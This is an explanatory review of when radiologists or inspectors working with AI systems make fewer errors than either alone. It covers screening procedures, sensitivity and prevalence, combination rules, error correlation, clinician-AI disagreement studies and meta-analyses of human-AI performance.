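# Human-AI complementarity in medical image reading and safety inspection: where AI with human oversight reduces errors and where it does not

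## How are images read and products inspected, and how are mistakes counted?

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI system can make fewer errors on a task together than either would alone. Researchers have tested it in medical image reading, where a radiologist or another trained reader looks for disease in a mammogram or another scan. They have also tested it in inspection, where inspectors look for problems such as a bad solder joint on a circuit board, a crack in a weld or a weapon in a suitcase. In both kinds of work, people look through many normal images to find the few with something wrong, and they can err by missing a real problem or raising a false alarm. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical error rate of 20% to 30% for most industrial inspection tasks, a figure that goes back to research from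 1975.

Engineers train the AI systems in these fields on large collections of images. For each new image, a system typically returns a score for how suspicious the image looks, often with a box around the suspicious spot. Like people, these systems miss things and raise false alarms. How much they help depends partly on the procedure they are added to.

### One mammogram and one circuit board

Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years. *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"*, from the PRAIM study of AI in the German programme, describes the steps. Two radiologists independently look at the images, along with any earlier mammograms. If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman goes back to routine screening. If at least one does, a group of radiologists meets in a consensus conference to decide whether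 to recall her for further tests, such as magnified mammograms, ultrasound or MRI. If the suspicion remains, a doctor usually takes a tissue sample (a biopsy), and the laboratory determines whether it is cancer.

In double reading, two people read each image independently. In arbitration, another reader or a group makes a further decision. England requires two readers for breast screening but leaves other arrangements to local services, according to the NHS document *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024). Some services arbitrate only when the readers disagree. Others also arbitrate when both readers recommend recalling the woman, usually to reduce a high recall rate. Services also differ in whether the second reader knows the first reader's decision. In the United States, one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

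A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. According to earlier research cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, double reading alone raises the recall rate compared with single reading, while double reading followed by consensus or arbitration lowers it. Arbitration can only remove women from the recall list. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect using records from two London centres. If one human reader's suspicion had been enough for a recall, the centres would have recalled 8.7% of the women without cancer. Arbitration cut that to 3.5%, but it also dismissed about 7% of the cancers that the programme had originally found.

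Circuit boards go through the steps in a different order. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes a line that solders components onto the surface of a board. Straight after soldering, a machine photographs the joints, measures how far a part has shifted or turned, among other things, and compares the results with limits set by a test engineer. Boards within the limits move on, and the rest go to a manual station, where an operator looks at them and finds that many are fine. Some lines add another check. In *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), the operator marks each flagged pin good or bad, and a second person examines the bad ones under a microscope to see whether they are "false scrap".

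In breast screening, people traditionally see every image, but on this kind of inspection line they see only what the machine has flagged. Like the arbitrator, the operator can remove false alarms but cannot recover defects the machine missed.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the trouble with rare things

Sensitivity is the share of real cancers or defects that the reader or machine flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people or sound items that it does not flag. Machine-learning papers often call sensitivity "recall", which is different from the recall rate that screening programmes report, the percentage of screened women they call back. Programmes also report a cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

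Manufacturers use different terms for the same errors. A defect that gets past inspection is an escape or a slip, and a sound item that inspection rejects is a false reject or a false call. Escapes reach the next stage of production or the customer. False rejects cost money and waste good parts, and in large numbers they reduce operators' confidence in the machine, as *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) points out.

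If 70 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity finds 56 of the cancers and misses 14. The reader also gives a false alarm to 3% of the 9,930 women without breast cancer, or about 298. The programme therefore recalls 354 women, about one in six of whom has cancer. The cancer detection rate is 5.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate is 3.5%.

The one-in-six figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real:

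positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is how common the cancer or defect is among everything examined, and it does most of the work here. Keep the same reader and suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 women have cancer. Now three alarms in four are real. Suppose instead that only 7 have it, and the figure drops to about one in 55. The reader has become no worse. There are simply far more healthy women to be wrong about. (Rarity may also change how people look, which is a separate matter.)

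Defects can be extremely rare in industry. See and colleagues mention production systems with defect rates of one in a million. At that rate, an inspector with 97% specificity would reject about 30,000 sound items for every defective one, and might still miss the defect. To get back to one real alarm in six, the inspector would need a specificity of around 99.9996%.

Rarity also makes plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, close to useless. The reader in the example is right 96.9% of the time, but someone who cleared all 10,000 women without looking would be right 99.3% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this. The reader scores 88.5% and the person who never looks scores 50%. Pfab and Rothering make the same criticism of research on circuit boards. In their data about 99 of every 100 alarms were false, so a program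 that dismissed every alarm would be about 99% accurate while missing all the flagged defects. They instead required a useful program to clear at least 40% of the false alarms without human review and let through at most 1% of the real defects.

An AI system's sensitivity depends on its threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Whoever installs the system chooses the threshold, and a lower one detects more cancers but raises more false alarms. Many papers avoid relying on a single threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A perfect system scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, advise readers to give the AUC less weight than sensitivity and specificity. The AUC includes performance at thresholds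 that no screening programme would use, and two systems with the same AUC can behave very differently at the threshold a programme chooses.

### Misses are hard to count

Doctors identify a false alarm when further tests find no cancer. They don't take biopsies from women whose mammograms looked normal, so they discover a missed cancer only if the woman later develops symptoms or the next screen picks up the tumour.

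An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. In England there are about 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened, compared with about 9 cancers found at screening, according to the NHS document *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024). NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives a similar figure for cancers found at screening in its latest annual count, 19,291 cancers or 9.0 per 1,000. Women in England are screened every three years. In programmes that screen every two years, the interval cancer rate ranges from 0.8 to 3.0 per 1,000, according to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*.

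Not all interval cancers are reading errors. In about 80% of those in England, the earlier mammogram shows no cancer, even in hindsight. Another 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have judged them normal, and 7% are cancers that most readers would have caught. The programme's sensitivity therefore depends heavily on what counts as a miss. It is 75% (9 out of 12) if every interval cancer counts, about 94% if only those visible on the earlier mammogram count, and about 98% if only those that most readers would have caught count.

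Reviewers also disagree on which interval cancers count as missed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists judged 37 of 119 Swiss interval cancers, or 31%, to be potentially missed. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports on 46 cases from a three-dimensional form of mammography. Radiologists called 17% of them false negatives and 41% true negatives, and put the rest in between. Some of this variation must come from the classification rules. The English programme reserves its worst category for cancers so obvious that all the reviewers would have recalled the woman, and any disagreement moves the case to a milder category.

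Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round. By that count, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48%, compared with 92.6% when only cancers found at the original screen were counted. The 48% figure is a harsh standard, since some of the later tumours may not have been visible, or may not have existed, at the original screen. It still leaves room for a reader or a machine to do better than the original readers did.

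If a study counts only screen-detected cancers, a human reader flagged every cancer it counts. Before arbitration, the original pair of readers detects 100% of them by construction, so an AI system can at best match that. If the AI flags a tumour that both readers missed and nobody follows the woman up, the study records a false alarm. Ciurescu and colleagues therefore accepted only studies in which women with negative results had stayed free of cancer for at least 12 months, a minimum still shorter than the gap between screens in most of Europe.

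The choice of which cancers to count can also make an AI look better than it is. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a study of the Norwegian programme, the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 93% of the screen-detected cancers but only 38% of the interval cancers. An AI can also flag a woman who has cancer by luck. In the 46-case review, the AI marked the site of the cancer in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

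Factory error counts can also leave out missed defects. Pfab and Rothering's slip rate, for example, covers only boards that the camera had already flagged, so it excludes defects that the camera missed. But a factory can re-inspect the products it passed, whereas no screening programme could biopsy everyone it screened. In *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023), which deals with sensors for a particle detector at CERN, the inspector sees the images that the AI flagged plus 10% of those it judged normal. To measure the error rates, people also labelled all 5,030 images from fifteen sensor scans by hand.

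### The jobs an AI can have

"AI with human oversight" covers several arrangements, and in some of them no human sees the image.

| Role of the AI | What it does | What human oversight means |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Shows marks or a score to the person reading | A person makes every decision and can ignore the AI |
| Second reader | Takes the place of one of the two readers | One person reads every image, and people usually arbitrate disagreements |
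| Third reader | Adds a vote to those of two human readers | Two people read every image, and people arbitrate if the AI alone raises an alarm |
| Triage | Sorts images by score to decide how much human reading each one gets | Two people, one person or nobody, depending on the score |
| Sole decision-maker | Its output is the decision | People set the threshold and audit the results afterwards |

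*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found two ways of using AI as the second reader. In one, a human settles disagreements between the AI and the radiologist. In the other, an alarm from either leads to recall without arbitration. Triage schemes vary more. Some automatically clear the lowest-scoring images, between 20% and 70% of the total, and a few also automatically recall the women with the highest scores. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every image, and the AI score decided only whether a second one did. When a triage system clears an image by itself, the AI is the sole decision-maker, whatever the scheme as a whole is called. The same is true of the camera on the circuit-board line for every board it passes.

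Decision support can also come after a radiologist's first judgment. The German software in PRAIM had a "safety net" that showed an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI's score was very high. The alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

As of July 2026, the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favoured giving AI support to two human readers, but advised against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. The guideline group rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for both recommendations.

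### Better than what?

A claim that AI reduces errors needs a comparison with the accuracy of one human, two humans, or standalone AI, where the AI's output is taken as the decision.

Suppose the readers and the AI examine the same 70 cancers, with invented results and the same number of false alarms throughout. One reader alone finds 50. Two readers with arbitration find 56. The AI alone finds 58, and one reader with AI support finds 57. A manufacturer could truthfully say that its product helps a radiologist find seven more cancers. A programme that already uses double reading would find only one more, but would save a good deal of reading time. The reader with AI support also finds one fewer cancer than the AI alone. If the reader had cut the AI's false alarms from 500 to 300, missing that one cancer might well be an acceptable trade-off, which is why a comparison needs both sensitivity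 and specificity.

Readers can easily lose track of which comparison a study has made. Of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, two come from the United States and eleven from countries with double reading, but a German study among the eleven used only the first reader's decision as its baseline. Ciurescu and colleagues distinguished standalone accuracy from the effect on a whole programme, and chose not to pool implementation studies whose comparators differed.

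Complementarity in the strict sense requires the combined system to be more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. The hypothetical system above does not qualify because it is no more accurate than the AI alone. A hospital with one reader per image might still want it, but a European programme deciding whether to give up its second reader would first compare it with two human readers.

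## When can a human and an AI together do better than either alone?

An AI can make a person more accurate without the two of them achieving complementarity, as with the hypothetical reader who found more cancers with AI support but fewer than the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity through a loss, a number that measures the errors on a set of cases. The pair achieves it when

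loss of the pair < the smaller of the two losses, human alone and AI alone

Human augmentation is the weaker standard. It only requires the pair to make fewer errors than the human alone. Many researchers call complementarity "synergy".

Ferrario and colleagues point out that meeting the definition of complementarity guarantees little. The definition is relative, so a pair that is right on 58% of scans meets it if its members are right on 55% and 56% alone. Nobody can check whether a pair meets it until the true diagnoses are known, so it can't guide a decision about the scan being read. It also leaves out the size of the gain and the time the person spent achieving it. Whether a pair meets the definition also depends on which errors one counts, as even the simplest ways of combining two verdicts show.

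### Two fixed rules

Suppose the human and the AI each flag 80% of cancers and raise a false alarm on 3% of healthy women. Suppose also that their errors are independent, both among women with cancer and among healthy women, so an error by one does not change the chance of an error by the other.

Under an "either alarms" rule, the programme recalls a woman if the human or the AI flags her. It misses a cancer only if both miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so sensitivity rises to 96%. A healthy woman avoids a false alarm only if both clear her, which happens 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.1% of the time, so false alarms rise to about 5.9%.

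Under a "both must alarm" rule, sensitivity falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and false alarms fall to 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the traditional names for these rules, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

Here is what they do to a group of 10,000 women of whom 70 have cancer:

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | All errors | Balanced accuracy |
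|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI alone | 14 | 298 | 312 | 88.5% |
| Either alarms | 3 | 587 | 590 | 95.0% |
| Both must alarm | 25 | 9 | 34 | 82.0% |

A claim of complementarity means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. By plain accuracy, "both must alarm" easily does better than either party alone, with 34 errors against 312, although it misses 11 more cancers. This is because cancer is so rare here that plain accuracy depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. By balanced accuracy, "either alarms" achieves complementarity and "both must alarm" does not.

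A single reader could also find more cancers by raising the alarm more readily, but not as many as the pair finds. In the usual textbook model, suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy women and one for women with cancer. A single reader, human or AI, with the accuracy assumed here and a false alarm rate of 5.9% would find about 88% of the cancers. The pair finds 96%, eight points more, because the two readers' errors are independent.

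### When the errors overlap

Independence is a generous assumption. A faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for everyone, and a harmless shadow that looks like cancer may fool both parties. The formulas for dependent tests, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to tests for a disease of sheep, add one term, the covariance:

share of cancers both miss = (1 − sensitivity₁) × (1 − sensitivity₂) + covariance

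With two parties at 80% sensitivity, the covariance is 0.16 times the correlation between their misses. The same correction applies to false alarms, where the covariance is 0.0291 times the correlation. A correlation of 0 means independent errors, and a correlation of 1 means that the two always err on the same images. If the correlation is the same for misses and false alarms, the results are as follows:

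| Correlation | Either alarms: sensitivity | Either alarms: false alarms | Both must alarm: sensitivity | Both must alarm: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 5.9% | 64% | 0.09% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 5.2% | 68% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 4.5% | 72% | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 3.7% | 76% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 3.0% | 80% | 3.0% |

As the human's and the AI's errors become more correlated, both rules approach the accuracy of one party alone. At a correlation of 0.5, "either alarms" finds 88% of cancers with a 4.5% false alarm rate. One party alone, with its threshold lowered to give the same false alarm rate, would find about 85%, so the advantage of using both has fallen from eight percentage points to three. If the human and the AI never missed the same cancer, "either alarms" would find all of them.

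Fanshawe and colleagues show how misleading it can be to assume that two tests make errors independently. They looked at patients who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test had 90% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity. If the errors had been independent, calling a patient positive when either test was positive would have given 99% sensitivity and 81.1% specificity. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, and specificity was 86.4%. Only ten of the patients had cancer, and repeating one test is an extreme case of shared errors. Humans and AI systems often make different kinds of errors, which is why combining them is appealing.

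A person who weighs the AI's output by judgment, without a fixed rule, may also double-count information that both have used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the AI's output as new evidence even where it rests on information they have already considered. In this model, complementarity is possible only if this overlap is not too large and the AI's strength falls within a certain range. Below that range, the double counting does more harm than the advice does good, and above it, the AI makes fewer errors alone. More overlap narrows the range from both ends.

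The overlap between human and AI errors may also be hard to reduce. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models did not meet its conditions on error correlation across a set of forecasting benchmarks, and that prompts meant to make the models err on different questions from humans had limited effect. These results may not apply to reading mammograms, though, because forecasting is a very different task and image-reading systems are trained on different data.

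### Who wins the disagreements?

A fixed rule treats every disagreement between a radiologist and an AI alike, but a radiologist can look at the image again and decide each case on its merits. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out how good those decisions have to be.

They record each case as three digits. The digits stand for the human's first verdict, the AI's verdict and the final decision, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Where there are only two possible verdicts, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", four codes cover the disagreements that matter:

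| Code | What happened |
|---|---|
| 101 | The human was right, the AI was wrong, and the human's verdict stood |
| 010 | The human was wrong, the AI was right, and the human's verdict stood |
| 011 | The human was wrong, the AI was right, and the AI's verdict prevailed |
| 100 | The human was right, the AI was wrong, and the AI's verdict prevailed |

Assume that the final decision keeps every verdict on which the human and the AI agree. (This rules out the codes 001 and 110.) The pair then achieves complementarity if and only if

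Pr(101) > Pr(010), and
Pr(011) > Pr(100)

Campagner and colleagues name two conditions. "Human correction" requires that when the human and the AI disagree and the human's verdict prevails, the human is right more often than wrong. "Algorithmic correction" requires the same of the AI when its verdict prevails.

The pair's accuracy can differ from the AI's only on cases where the human and the AI disagree and the pair adopts the human's verdict. The pair gains a correct answer over the AI in each 101 case (human right, AI wrong, pair right) and loses one in each 010 case (human wrong, AI right, pair wrong), so it is more accurate than the AI exactly when 101 cases outnumber 010 cases. Likewise, it is more accurate than the human exactly when 011 cases outnumber 100 cases. If the AI is more accurate than the human, a pair that beats the AI also beats the human, so only the comparison with the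 AI needs checking.

The conditions also explain why "either alarms" did so badly on plain accuracy. Among the 10,000 women, the human flags about 300 whom the AI does not, and only about 11 of them have cancer. The "either alarms" rule accepts all 300 alarms, so it is wrong about the other 289 women.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues then applied the codes to seven datasets from earlier experiments. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis without help, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer.

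In one experiment, 12 radiologists judged knee injuries on MRI scans. Their first answers were right 76% of the time, and the AI was right 80% of the time. After seeing the AI's advice, the radiologists were right 77% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so human correction fails and the pair did worse than the AI alone. Algorithmic correction holds. When the radiologists switched to the AI's answer, they were right 46 times and wrong 21 times, which is why they ended up slightly more accurate than they had started. They also changed 12 answers that the AI had agreed with, and 11 of those changes were for the worse.

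The radiologists could have gained a lot from the AI's answers. The radiologist and the AI both started and ended with the wrong answer in only 82 of the 1,548 recorded decisions. Someone who settled every disagreement correctly and left the other answers alone would have scored about 94%. But the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 16% of the time.

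The endoscopists in a study of colorectal lesions were much more willing to change their minds. In the study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. They scored 77% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 80%. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own diagnosis rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and switched to the AI's rightly 827 times and wrongly 540 times. Both conditions hold comfortably. When the endoscopists were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction 77% of the time.

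Some of that gain may not come from the AI's advice. When the AI agreed with their first verdict, endoscopists still changed a wrong verdict to the right one in 245 cases and abandoned a right verdict in 173. The net gain of 72 correct answers is a fifth of the improvement over the endoscopists' first answers, and some of it might have come from a second look at the clip, even without AI.

Three of the seven studies showed complementarity:

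| Task | AI | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Held out rightly / wrongly | Switched rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy video | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
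| Ulcerative colitis activity | Simulated | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | Real | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | Real | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all three successes it was less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap" and explain that a strong AI can lead people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it. The counts fit under-reliance better, because across the four failures clinicians wrongly kept their own verdict 1,339 times and wrongly gave way to the AI only 169 times.

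These results call for caution, partly because five of the seven studies showed clinicians simulated AI advice rather than the output of a working system. When researchers write the advice themselves, they also choose which cases it gets wrong, so the overlap with human errors may be very different from that of a real product. Both studies with a real AI showed complementarity, but the one with the nine-point gain used only 12 X-ray images. Accuracy in these studies also counts a missed lesion and a false alarm as equally bad.

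The method requires the person to record an answer before seeing the AI's output. If a radiologist's software marks the image from the start, there is no such answer, and nobody can tell which errors the AI corrected and which it caused.

### Why no rule is safe in advance

Campagner and colleagues describe what must have happened for a human-AI pair to do better than either alone. A hospital would prefer a rule it could adopt beforehand, knowing it would do no harm. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved that almost no such rule exists in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

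The assumptions seem to favour collaboration. Two or more parties judge each case, which has a yes-or-no answer. Each party states a calibrated probability, so exactly 80% of the scans to which the radiologist gives an 80% chance of cancer show cancer. A fixed rule, with no element of chance, turns the stated probabilities into a verdict. The aim is to get as many verdicts right as possible. Nobody has information about how the parties' judgments relate to each other.

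Peng and colleagues call a rule "reliable" if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party in every possible situation, which is a very low bar. They call a rule "non-collaborative" if it always follows the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain. They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party are therefore all less accurate than every party in some situations.

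In an invented example, a radiologist and an AI judge the same 200 scans, and each gives every scan either an 80% or a 30% chance of cancer.

- Both say 80% on 80 scans, and all 80 show cancer.
- Both say 30% on 80 scans, and 30 of them show cancer.
- On the other 40 scans one says 80% and the other says 30%, with each on the high side 20 times. None of these scans shows cancer.

Following the more confident of a human and an AI can be less accurate than following either one alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose both read the same 200 scans. Each gives an 80% probability of cancer to 100 scans, of which 80 show cancer, and 30% to the other 100, of which 30 do. If each calls cancer when its probability is above 50%, each makes 50 errors and scores 75%. They disagree on 40 scans, none of which show cancer. The party that said 80% counts as more confident on all 40, because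 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. Following the more confident party therefore produces 40 errors on these scans, for a total of 70 and a score of 65%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% on the disputed scans, so it makes the same errors.

In this example, requiring both to raise an alarm would have scored 85%. But if all 40 disputed scans had shown cancer, that rule would have scored 65%, and the calibrated probabilities could have been the same. The hospital can't tell which situation it is in from the stated probabilities alone.

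One strategy that keeps its guarantee is to put one party in charge and let the other overrule it only when certain, at a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A calibrated party that is certain is right, even if the other disagrees. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because it is accurate only on average across all the scans given that probability, and the true rate may be quite different for the few on which the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest that in practice the second party would correct only obvious mistakes. This weakens the guarantee, since no real radiologist or AI is always right when it seems sure.

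The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every possible situation, and a rule without such a guarantee may still work well in a particular clinic. Peng and colleagues identify two things that can still make collaboration work. One is that the human and the AI make errors independently, which nobody can ensure. The other is data that records, for each past case, the human's judgment, the AI's judgment and the true outcome. A hospital with such records could learn whether disputed scans are usually harmless or usually cancer. Systems that learn when to hand a case to a person use this kind of data. A radiologist who re-examines the image also has more information than two probabilities, so the theorem doesn't rule out the gains that the endoscopists made.

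### What happened in 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often people and AI systems do better together than either does alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

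They used Hedges' g to put such different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On average, the combination did better than the human alone (g = 0.64), so the AI augmented the human. But it did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity on average.

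The comparison is slightly biased against the human-AI pair, because the baseline is whichever of the two scored higher alone in that experiment, and the higher of two measured scores tends to be partly due to luck. But this bias can't explain the large difference Vaccaro and colleagues found between two groups of experiments. The combination beat both the human and the AI when the human alone was more accurate (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Even so, the combination improved on the human by more in the second group than in the first.

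One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In judging hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

A simpler explanation than theirs may also contribute. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision. If people tend to keep their own verdict, as the clinicians in the four failed studies did, the habit does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI and a lot when they are less accurate. If errors on the hotel reviews were independent, a person scoring 55% who disagreed with an AI scoring 73% would be right only 31% of the time. To beat the AI, that person would have to overrule it selectively and be right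 in more than half of those cases.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its confidence, made no significant difference to complementarity in these experiments.

### Do these results apply to the systems of 2026?

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to image reading, partly because many of the experiments used AI that was dated even at the time. About 29% of the comparisons involved simple statistical models, and another 18% involved no working AI, only advice staged by the researchers. Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the AI was a simple model (g = −0.59), but about as well when it used deep learning (−0.02), the kind of AI used in modern image reading. Image tasks averaged 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.36, so they showed no clear gain or loss. These tasks included pictures of birds and satellite images as well as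 medical scans, and many of the participants were online workers with no special training.

Results also improved over time, from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, but newer evidence suggests that better AI was not solving the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, the combination did better than the human alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

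For this update, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The update covers only generative AI, so it excludes typical mammography systems, which score images and do not produce text or pictures.

The finding most likely to carry over is that it matters whether the human or the AI is more accurate alone. It appears in the 2024 analysis and in the seven clinical studies, and the way people handle disagreements with the AI is a plausible explanation. It also implies that complementarity may become harder to achieve as AI improves. A radiologist with a better AI will probably make fewer errors than before, but the AI alone may make fewer still, and the radiologist is less likely to be right when overruling it. Whether a hospital has reached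 that point depends on how accurate its own readers and its own AI are when tested separately on the same cases. Researchers seldom provide that comparison. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 update had tested the AI alone.

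## Do humans and AI systems make different mistakes?

A radiologist and an AI gain most from working together if they rarely miss the same cancers. There are reasons to expect this. Radiologists can miss a cancer because they don't expect to find it or because they stop looking too soon. An AI system does the same calculation on every image, but its accuracy depends on how closely the image resembles its training data.

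### How people miss things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original laboratory experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for a target on a screen. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

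In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms with invented names, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a large American teaching hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. One of 14 radiologists read each case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing that it was an experiment. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session.

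False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, though this difference could be due to chance. Radiologists in the clinic may have needed more evidence before raising an alarm, which could explain some of the extra misses there. In the textbook model with two bell curves, a reader who became cautious enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would miss about 17% of cancers, still well below the 30% missed in the clinic. The rest of the gap may come from shorter searches or from other differences between a clinic and a laboratory. Evans and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would take thousands of normal mammograms.

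The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and making them slow down, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only change that helped was adding short bursts in which targets appeared often and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

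An AI's score for an image doesn't depend on how many cancers came before it, so it doesn't miss a higher proportion of cancers when they are rare. In reader studies, a large share of the images usually show cancer. If radiologists find a higher proportion of the cancers in these studies than they do at work, the studies understate how much an AI could add.

People also tend to stop looking after they have found something. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", and *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of research on it. In *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), people looked for faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Some people saw each hard-to-see face alone, and others saw it together with an easy one. Sixty members of the public found 58% of the hard faces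 shown alone and 48% of those shown with an easy face. Eighteen radiologists found 69% and 50% respectively.

The members of the public seem to have given up too early. They searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when they missed a hard face that was alone in the picture, but only 12.8 seconds when they had found an easy face and missed the hard one. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that a common way of measuring satisfaction of search exaggerates the effect. When they corrected two of their own datasets, the effect was no longer significant. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction and the effect remained. Looking for faces in a forest is different from reading a mammogram, where the worst case would be a radiologist who finds a harmless spot and overlooks a cancer elsewhere.

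Eye-tracking studies suggest that more than a third of missed cancers are missed because the radiologist never looks at the right place, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

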